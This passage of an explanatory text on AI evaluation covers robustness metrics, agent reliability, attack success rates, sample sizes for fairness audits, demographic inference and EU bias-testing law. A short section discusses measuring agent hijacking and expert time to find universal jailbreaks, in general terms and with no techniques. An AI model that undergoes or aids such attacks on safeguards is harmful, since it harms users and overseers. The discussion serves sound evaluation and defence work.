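The practitioners' comments led to one requirement that the researchers had missed, that auditors should list the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This matters for a company that builds its assistant on another firm's model, because that firm could update the model the day after the test.

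### Common corruptions

Much of the work on robustness metrics began with programs that recognise objects in photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which tests these programs on corrupted copies of ordinary photos. It uses 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, each at five levels of severity.

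Some corruptions make recognition much harder than others. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that evaluators allow for this by dividing a model's errors by those of a baseline model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) uses the standard baseline, an early neural network called AlexNet. For each kind of corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths)

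The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results, and a value below 1 means fewer errors than AlexNet.

A model can get a low corruption error just by being better at recognising objects in general. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 40% of clean photos and an average of 80% of noisy ones, while a newer model is wrong on 20% and 60%. The newer model's corruption error for noise is 60 / 80 = 0.75, even though noise adds 40 points to the error rate of both models. The relative corruption error, using the formula in *DFM-X* (2023), subtracts each model's clean error first, which gives (60 − 20) / (80 − 40) = 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a roughly similar pattern in real models, with relative corruption robustness barely changing between AlexNet and the later ResNet family.

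A good mean corruption error is evidence that a model makes fewer errors than the baseline on average, with each of these corruptions weighted equally. It doesn't show that the model handles any particular corruption well, and a carmaker in Norway should care more about snow than about the average. The choice of corruptions also affects the result. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that benchmark designers have no objective criterion for choosing which to include. If a benchmark contains three similar kinds of blur, models that handle blur well get credit for it three times.

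Developers can also spoil a robustness test by training a model on the corruptions the test uses. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, warns against this because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions that are new to it.

### Worst-case changes and proofs

A corruption benchmark uses the same changes for every model. A worst-case test looks for the change that does most damage to the model in question, within a size limit *ε*. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x* and *y* is the right answer, then

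worst-case accuracy = share of test cases in which *f*(*x* + *d*) = *y* for every change *d* no larger than *ε*

Testers can't try every possible change to an image, so they search for ones that make the model fail. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 images, and the testers find small changes that make it fail on 300 of those 900. They report a worst-case accuracy of 60%. This is the highest the true figure could be, though it is easily mistaken for a guaranteed minimum. A better search might make the model fail on more images.

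A guarantee requires a proof. The certified radius of an input is a distance within which someone has proved that no change alters the model's decision. The calculation is easy for a very simple hiring screen. Let the score be 0.6 × experience + 0.8 × test result, and suppose an applicant scores 0.5 above the cut-off. If her two inputs change by a combined straight-line distance *r*, her score changes by at most

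√(0.6² + 0.8²) × *r* = *r*

so no change smaller than 0.5 can turn her pass into a rejection. For a neural network, an analyst can instead prove a limit *L* on how quickly the score changes, just as in the formula for individual fairness. The certified radius is then the distance between the score and the cut-off, divided by *L*. With a distance of 0.2 and an *L* of 4, it is 0.05. Provable limits tend to be pessimistic, so the smallest change that really alters the decision is often larger.

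Certified accuracy at *ε* is the share of test cases that the model gets right and whose certified radius is at least *ε*. It is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, whereas a search gives an upper limit. If the image model's certified accuracy is 45% and the search gives 60%, its true worst-case accuracy is between the two.

A robustness proof covers only changes up to a certain size, and the way it measures size can be a poor match for what people care about. Fog alters almost every pixel in a photo by more than a typical certified radius allows, though a driver can still see the road. In text, adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

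### Data from a different source

Distribution shift means that the data a system receives in use differ statistically from its training data. The usual metric is the drop in accuracy from data like the training data to data from the new source.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a speech recogniser is right for 95% of men's sentences and 85% of women's. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy is 90%. In a call centre where 80% of callers are women, its accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87%, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged. In other cases the inputs are new, as in ISO's draft example of a recogniser built for the German of Germany that has to handle Austrian German. Worst-group accuracy helps to prepare for a new mix, because the average can't fall below it for any mix of the tested groups, but accuracy on a new dialect can be lower.

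A good result on shifted data applies only to that shift, so developers have to watch for other changes after release.

The same caution applies across families of metrics. Owotogbe and colleagues describe robustness as condition-specific. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against worst-case changes, which other researchers had already defeated, still made a model substantially more robust to common perturbations. Someone who tested only those perturbations would have judged the defence favourably. This can happen because a model's average score over ordinary changes can be high even when a few damaging changes remain, which are all an attacker needs.

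### Rewordings and repeated runs

Evaluators of language models can't easily measure the size of a change to a sentence, so they write several versions of a request that mean the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy on the rewordings by the accuracy on the original wording and cap the result at 1. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of questions right as first written, and 82%, 79%, 76%, 75% and 63% in five rewordings. The average across the rewordings is 75%, so the ratio is 75 / 80 = 0.94. It is better to report both this ratio and the spread between the best and worst rewording, here 19 points, because the ratio can be close to 1 even when users who write in the worst style get much less accurate answers.

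Results can also vary when nothing changes, as the CV shortlists did in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to issue a refund or change a booking. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, let *p* be the share of successful runs, and define outcome consistency as the average of

(2*p* − 1)²

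over all tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. At *p* = 0.8 the score is already down to 0.36, and at 0.5 it is zero. With only five runs per task, though, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly.

Another metric is the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The chance that at least one succeeds is almost 1. Programmers often use this "at least one" figure, which is reasonable when they can test each piece of code and throw away the failures. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the all-*k* metric because customers can't discard a failed attempt, such as a refund sent to the wrong account.

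To estimate it from *n* attempts of which *c* succeeded, evaluators calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They then average over tasks. With 18 successes in 20 attempts and *k* = 8, the estimate is 43,758 / 125,970 = 0.35. Raising the observed 0.9 to the eighth power would give 0.43, but that shortcut is too high on average, since a lucky set of runs inflates the result more than an unlucky one lowers it.

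Agents with the same average success rate of 0.9 can behave very differently. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task is 0.43. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, that figure is 0.90, and its operator can avoid giving it the tasks it can't do. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, recommend separating the randomness between attempts from the differences between tasks. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty due to randomness, so they can't replace a wider set of tasks.

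### What recent tests of agents found

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks in retail, hotel and travel booking, car insurance and two kinds of staff support, with 20 attempts at each. A simulated user made a request and supplied details when the agent asked. A program then checked the final state of the company's database, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record, even if its message to the user was convincing.

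| Model | Success on a single attempt | Success on all 20 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

The last column measures consistency by dividing all-attempts success by single-attempt success. The ratio comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), which uses three attempts. Claude Opus 5 is only about nine points ahead of Kimi-K3 on single attempts, but it succeeds on every attempt at far more tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, so there are many tasks it almost never gets wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but can't be relied on for many of them.

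Success rates also varied widely between types of work, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% of attempts in retail but 50.0% in booking, where GPT-5.4 reached 68.1%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 managed 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance. A company choosing an agent for insurance work could therefore be badly misled by its results in retail.

A small gap between occasional and consistent success can mean that a model consistently fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got everything right in all three attempts on 31% of one group of tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54%. On another group of 18 tasks, there was no gap because it never succeeded.

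Rabanser and colleagues looked at reliability more broadly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats. Their 12 metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

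Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most models coped well with broken tools, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Recent models were better calibrated, but their discrimination had not improved on the research tasks, so an agent's confidence on those tasks was still a poor guide to which results needed checking. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

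The study used only two benchmarks and one set-up for each, so other agents built on the same models might behave differently. Another language model judged the safety violations. Some of the choices behind the scores are also open to argument. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that makes a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that exposes customers' private data in 1% of them. This is the same difficulty as in a risk register, where the result depends on the numbers someone attaches to the levels.

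Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't make up for rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids a combined score and recommends setting a minimum result for each metric before the runs begin. That seems better for a company deciding whether to release an agent, since a combined score is mostly useful for ranking.

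### Attack success rates

The tests of agents described above involve ordinary users and accidents. To measure resistance to people who want a system to misbehave, testers attack it and report

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

This number means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker made. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. The same system could have a published rate of 1% or 98%, depending on whether the testers reported the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of attackers' goals achieved within 392 attempts.

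Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers were trying to measure the same thing and measured it validly. The testers need the same definition of success, range of harmful goals, and conditions, including what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who can inspect a model's internal workings, for example, has a much easier job than a member of the public who can only chat with it. The paper compares mismatched measurements to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that no hypothesis test can fix.

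Results also depend on the judge that decides whether an attack worked, as they did in the safety benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. If the judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, a system that tends to ramble will look less safe than one that answers less often but gives answers more usable to an attacker.

NIST draws similar lessons from its experiments on agent hijacking, in which an outsider gets an agent to act against its user's interests. It found that measuring attack success over several attempts may give more realistic results, and that results for individual tasks can add useful detail to the overall rate. It also advises evaluators to keep adapting their tests. Defences that scored well on fixed test sets have repeatedly done poorly against testers who adapt.

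Public competitions attract more testing than most companies can pay for. NIST helped analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. But a competition measures only what its participants achieved in the time they had, and a well-funded attacker may have more time.

Another option is to report directly how much effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a system's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, though the experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. A safeguard that takes far longer to defeat will put off many attackers even if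 it can't stop all of them. Hours of expert time are easier to turn into a robustness claim than a bare percentage, provided the developer states how skilled the experts were and what access they had.

### What robustness can cost

A system that never changes its answer is perfectly stable. If the hiring screen rejected all 1,500 applicants, it would pass any test that measured only changed decisions, and its decisions would be correct for the 57% who were unqualified. Real trade-offs are less extreme. The company could raise the filter's recall in French by blocking more answers that look slightly suspicious, but it would also block more harmless ones.

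A change can make a system more accurate for every group but less fair. Suppose background noise cuts a speech recogniser's accuracy to 60% for both men and women, and retraining on noisy recordings raises it to 80% for men and 62% for women. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy rises by 11 points, but there is a new 18-point gap between men and women that the average doesn't show. Whether this result is acceptable depends on what people use the recogniser for and whether more recordings of women would close the gap.

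Owotogbe and colleagues found reports of conflicts with accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability and cost. They want audits to record which conflicts the developer expected. But these conflicts are not inevitable. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, calibration and safety generally improved with model size, so a developer may be able to improve several measures at once by using a better model. It makes sense to measure accuracy, robustness and the gaps between groups on the same version of a system, since a company could otherwise quote each figure from whichever version did best.

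### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main set of international standards on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether a network behaves as required (ISO, 2023). The result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, so a network without a proof isn't necessarily fragile.

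Part 3 covers statistical methods, including most of the tests described above. It was still a draft when ISO members finished voting on it on 28 April 2026. The draft requires organisations to describe where they intend to use the system and which changes it should withstand. They must test those changes separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, since a camera may have to work in rain and darkness at once. The draft also recommends retesting a network after moving it to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can alter its outputs.

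The draft also describes a way to estimate the smallest change that would alter a network's decision. Unlike a certified radius, this estimate is statistical, and the draft recommends it only for comparing networks. Organisations set their own limits on how far performance may drop and have to justify them in writing, so two companies could both follow the standard while one allows a drop of two points and the other 20.

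## How much data a bias or robustness test needs

A limit on the gap between groups is useful only if the test has enough data to show whether a system exceeds it. With too little data, a test can miss bias in a screening system or find bias where there is none. Adding more applicants helps only if the tester knows which group each one belongs to.

### The same ratio with 500 people and with 50

The hiring screen selected 50% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 38% of 500 from group B. The impact ratio was 0.76 and *z* was about 4.4, well above the 1.96 that counts as significant. If only 50 people from group B had applied and the screen had selected 19 of them, the ratio would still be 0.76, but *z* would be about 1.7. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the screen treated both groups alike.

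A confidence interval shows how much the small group's size limits the precision of the estimated gap. The 95% interval is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and intervals calculated this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

| | 500 people in group B | 50 people in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 12 points (7 to 17) | 12 points (−2 to 26) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.86) | 0.76 (0.53 to 1.09) |

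With 50 people, the data are consistent with a screen that selects group B at about half the rate of group A, and also with one that slightly favours group B. With 500, the company can be confident that there is a gap, but not that the true ratio of selection rates is below the four-fifths limit, because the interval for the ratio still extends above 0.8.

The company has a record of every decision, so the ratio of 0.76 is exact for these applicants. The interval estimates the "true" ratio, meaning the one the screen would produce among future applicants. It is valid only if those applicants resemble the ones in the data.

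### Deciding the sample size beforehand

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. With 50 people in group B, the power to detect a true 12-point gap is only about 40%, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the screen is fair. With 500 people, the power is over 99%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for working out the sample size in advance. With equal numbers in both groups, the number needed in each is

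*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in A + variance in B) / gap²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the variance of a rate *r* is *r*(1 − *r*). To detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 38%, the company needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.250 + 0.236) / 0.12² ≈ 265 people per group.

The company's specification uses true positive rates, which need more data because only qualified applicants count. To detect a difference between rates of 80% and 70%, the company needs about 290 qualified people per group, nearly three times the 100 in its first test. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a gap of five points, the company's threshold, takes about 1,090 qualified people per group. Half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, so recruiters would have to judge about 2,200 applications from group A and 3,600 from group B. The company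 has 1,500 applications in all. It can still use five points as a trigger for action, but it can't expect one test to distinguish a five-point gap from no gap.

In Singh and colleagues' example of an income-prediction model, testing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as testing selection rates. They also show that each group's share of the sample should be proportional to the standard deviation of its metric, which is higher for true positive rates when few people in the group are qualified. For the ten-point gap, the best split is about 40% from group A and 60% from group B, for a total of roughly 1,540 applications. A random sample would match the real applicants, with two people from group A for each one from group B, and would need about 2,030.

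These calculations are for someone trying to show that a screen is unfair. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test and assume the screen is unfair until the data show otherwise. This seems right for a company that wants to advertise a fair screen, because under the usual test, collecting less data makes it more likely to pass. To show that the gap is under five points when it is really zero, the company would need about 1,000 qualified people per group.

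### Many small groups

A screen can treat women and ethnic minorities well on average and still treat women from one minority badly. To detect this, the company has to test combinations of categories. But two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,500 applicants would average fewer than 38 people in each.

Some groups are too small to provide significant evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of rejections that would count as significant evidence against a system, given the group's size and the overall rejection rate. The hiring screen rejects 54% of applicants, so the probability that it would reject all four members of a group by chance is 0.54⁴ = 8.5%. A group of four can therefore never provide significant evidence at the 5% level. In a group of ten, the result would be significant only if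 the screen rejected at least nine.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the screen is fair and the company runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, it should expect two significant results, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has to reach *z* = 3.2, which takes about twice as much data for the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics data, is less strict because it allows a small share of the significant results to be false alarms, so it is better for deciding which groups to investigate.

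Companies often summarise the results as the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this figure is too high on average, as are the other common summaries they examined. Suppose a model is right for exactly 80% of people in every group, and a team tests it on 5,000 people. If the team splits them into five age groups of 1,000, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will typically be about 3 points apart. If it splits them into 100 language groups of 50, they will be about 28 points apart. The team could easily conclude that the model discriminates more by language than by age, when the larger gap comes only from having more groups with fewer people in each.

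For the variance between groups, there is a simple correction:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error of those rates

Suppose a test has 100 groups of 50 examples each, and accuracy is 80%. Sampling error then adds a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 to the measured group accuracies. If those accuracies have a total variance of 0.0045, subtracting the sampling error leaves only 0.0013 for real differences between the groups. This reduces the estimated standard deviation between groups from 6.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

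Confidence intervals for these summaries can also be wrong. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time, which adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. In simulations where all groups truly had the same accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts. A version that corrects for both layers of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

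Lum, Zhang and Bower then tried both versions on a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, while the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove the model treated the groups equally, since the oldest age group made up just 0.1% of the test data. Leaving out such small groups would make the results less uncertain, but it would also exclude people who may already be badly served. It is better to collect more data about them, or to report that the test is inconclusive.

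### What a test with no failures proves

Developers of the assistant care about failures that are rare but serious, and a test may well find none. Suppose they send *n* requests and every answer is safe. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

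For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Developers need about 3,000 clean trials to claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to claim that it is below one in 100,000. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so they would then need about 4,700 trials to support the 0.1% claim.

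A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 13,000 requests. The count has to start again after each fix, because the earlier trials tested a different version, but the low chance of passing will tempt developers to carry on counting.

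The same calculation works for robustness claims, such as that the output filter catches at least 90% of harmful answers in French. Testing 29 harmful answers is enough if the filter catches them all, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The claim also allowed a drop of no more than 3 points from English, and comparisons usually need much more data than tests of a simple minimum. If the filter really catches 95% in both languages, showing that the drop is within 3 points takes about 830 harmful answers in each.

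The 3/*n* limit is too optimistic when trials are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 100 basic requests, each in 30 wordings. If the assistant handles one wording safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the test contains less information than 3,000 unrelated requests. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of wordings per request and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 194, and the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 0.1%. If *r* is 1, they are worth 100 and the limit is 3%.

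Trials can also fail together because of a shared cause. If the filter crashes under heavy traffic, 3,000 trials on a quiet afternoon count as one trial of that risk. Tuning the filter on the test requests beforehand also invalidates the limit.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Someone trying to get a poison recipe will look for unusual wordings, so their success rate can be far above a limit calculated from randomly chosen requests. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.125% after 3,000 trials with no detected failures.

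### When the company doesn't know who is in which group

The most direct way to find out who belongs to groups A and B is to ask. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited providers of AI hiring tools in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. That timing should reassure applicants that their answers won't affect the decision.

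Many people still won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. One provider ran an extra round of testing on the profiles of people who hadn't answered. This can show whether the tool's accuracy differs for them, but not whether the tool treats groups among them equally.

Companies and regulators in the United States often infer race instead, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). US fair-lending enforcement uses it, and Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers also contemplate inferring race. The method multiplies how common a surname is within each group by the group's share of the local population. Suppose 0.1% of people in group A and 0.4% in group B have a certain surname, and a neighbourhood is 70% group A and 30% group B. The probability that someone there with that surname belongs to group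 B is

(0.3 × 0.4%) / (0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 0.1%) = 63%

This method assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. It also requires a table of surnames by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. It was about as accurate as the standard method, and it also worked for religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry.

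The obvious next step is to put each person in their most likely group, but this usually makes gaps look smaller. If the outcome doesn't depend on someone's name once their race and location are known, Chasalow and colleagues show that in a given place

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and *b* is the share labelled B who really belong to A. Suppose *a* is 10% and *b* is 25% for the hiring screen. The people labelled A are then a mixture with a selection rate of 48.8%, and those labelled B have a rate of 41%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.8, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.84. Wrong labels alone have moved the screen to the other side of the four-fifths limit.

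Errors of this size are realistic. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters and misses 99% of those in the "Other" category. When Chasalow and colleagues gave each Florida voter the most likely label, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. When they added up the probabilities instead, they underestimated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) found a severe undercount of voters of colour in a widely used commercial voter file, and recommends using the probabilities directly where possible.

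The standard method for using these probabilities counts the person with a 63% chance of belonging to group B as 0.63 of a person in B and 0.37 in A. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), the resulting gap is still biased if outcomes differ by race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. For example, if a lender treats Black and White applicants who share a surname and a street differently, the calculation averages away part of the difference.

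Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in real small-business loan approvals by 43%. The errors were large for Black Americans and correlated with socioeconomic status, so a larger sample would not remove them. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the study compared BISG with race probabilities based on images rather than with self-reported race, so the 43% is itself an estimate.

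Chasalow and colleagues prefer a method that assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. This assumption is often more plausible for loans. It would be a poor one for a hiring screen that reads CVs, because some language models change their ratings when only the name changes.

The ICO rejects inferred data for monitoring bias in hiring tools. It found that providers could infer only broad categories of gender, ethnicity and age, and generally couldn't show that the results were accurate enough. They often made these inferences without a legal basis or the applicants' knowledge. Inferred ethnicity also has the same legal protection as disclosed ethnicity, so inferring it doesn't avoid the privacy problem. Still, when a company can't ask applicants, a probability-based estimate is probably better than none, provided the company treats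 a small gap as inconclusive.

A trusted third party can keep sensitive data away from the company. Applicants tell an independent organisation their ethnicity, the company sends it coded identities and decisions, and the organisation returns only totals for each group. It must withhold totals for very small groups, since the selection rate of a one-person group reveals what happened to that person. This arrangement protects privacy but doesn't improve the data. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which describes a system for LinkedIn, still uses BISG and acknowledges that gaps measured with it can be biased.

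If some groups remain unknown, the company can calculate how much they could matter. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this for New York's hiring audits, most of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose the hiring screen also processed 200 applicants of unknown group. At one extreme, all 200 belong to group B and the screen rejected them all. At the other, all 200 belong to group B and it selected them all. With group A's selection rate still at 50%, the limits are

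lowest ratio = (190 / 700) / 0.50 ≈ 0.54

highest ratio = (390 / 700) / 0.50 ≈ 1.11

At the top of this range, group B would have the highest selection rate, so the published figure of 0.76 doesn't show whether the screen disadvantages group B at all. Seventeen applicants whose group is unknown would have been enough to put the 0.8 limit in doubt.

The extremes are unlikely, and the company can narrow the range with what it knows. It has a record of which unknown applicants the screen selected. If the screen selected 90 of them, the most extreme ways of dividing the 200 between the two groups give ratios of 0.58 and 1.05. If the company instead ignores those outcomes and assumes that a third of the 200 belong to group B, as among the known applicants, the range is about 0.67 to 0.91. That assumption fails if people from one group are less willing to answer. These ranges leave out sampling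 error, which would widen them.

### What EU law allows

A bias test needs sensitive data about many people, but privacy law is meant to minimize the collection of such data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, with narrow exceptions. An annotated edition of *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The hiring company can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

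The AI Act's exception for testing bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union extended the exception because, according to the amendment's preamble, deployers can also cause bias, and systems outside the high-risk list can do harm, such as scoring tools that keep some groups from getting public permits. For the newly covered providers and deployers, the exception applies only to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

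The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to lower the standard for how necessary the data had to be, from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", for providers of high-risk AI systems. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported a wider exception because undetected bias could harm more people than the test itself. But they wanted to keep the stricter standard and limit the exception to sufficiently serious risks. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states restored the stricter standard for all systems.

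Article 4a applies only if no other data would do the job and the company deletes the data afterwards. Four further conditions must hold:

- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the sensitive data.
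- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not work.

A sample-size calculation could help with the last condition by showing how many people's ethnicity data the test requires. Synthetic applicants are enough to test whether changing a name changes a score, but they can't be used to measure the selection rates of real applicants. The ban on sharing makes it harder to use an outside auditor. A company relying on Article 4a apparently couldn't collect ethnicity data and pass it to a third party, so the third party would need its own legal basis to collect it.

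The article permits these tests but does not require them outside the high-risk duties. A company can therefore avoid learning about its biases by not recording ethnicity. A company that does test must delete the data afterwards, and may have to ask a new set of applicants for their ethnicity when it next wants to measure the gap.

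## Measuring again after a mitigation

When the hiring company first tested its screen, the true positive rate was 80% for group A and 70% for group B. After the company retrained the screen, the rate was 80% for both. These two tests are too small to show that retraining narrowed the gap. The first covered 100 qualified people from each group, and the second covered 500 from group A and 150 from group B. Allowing for sampling error in both tests, the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4.

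The company also retrained the screen because the first result was bad, and bad results tend to improve on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the true gap was 3 points all along. About 37% of tests the size of the first one would still show a gap above the five-point threshold, and the average gap in those tests would be about 9 points. The next test would show 3 points on average, even if the retraining had changed nothing.

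### Isolating the effect of a control

The simplest remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. The recruiters have already judged 1,500 applications, so the company can put them through the old screen at almost no cost. Suppose the old screen passes 105 of the 150 qualified people in group B and the new one passes 120. The new screen passes 18 people whom the old one rejected, and rejects 3 whom the old one passed. The standard error of the improvement is

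√(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)² / 150) / 150 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so the improvement of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. With a separate sample of 150 people for each version, the interval would be about 0 to 20. The paired test is more precise because the 129 people who get the same decision from both versions no longer add noise.

Everything else about the test has to stay the same too, including the number of attempts and, for a language model, the grader and its instructions. If a team switches to a more lenient grader between the two tests, the assistant will seem to have become safer.

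The test cases must also be ones nobody used to tune the control. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the assistant's filter on the same 200 harmful answers, and every version truly catches 90%. The best of the 20 will typically score about 94% by luck. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the team will overstate the filter's recall by about four points. The usual solution is to choose a version using one set of cases and measure it on another. But each time the team sees the result on the second set and changes something, those cases become tuning data too.

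A team can often switch a software control, such as a filter, off again. If harmful answers fall when the team turns the filter on and return to their old level when it turns the filter off, the filter is very likely the cause. If they stay low, something else changed. For example, the developer may have updated the underlying model that week.

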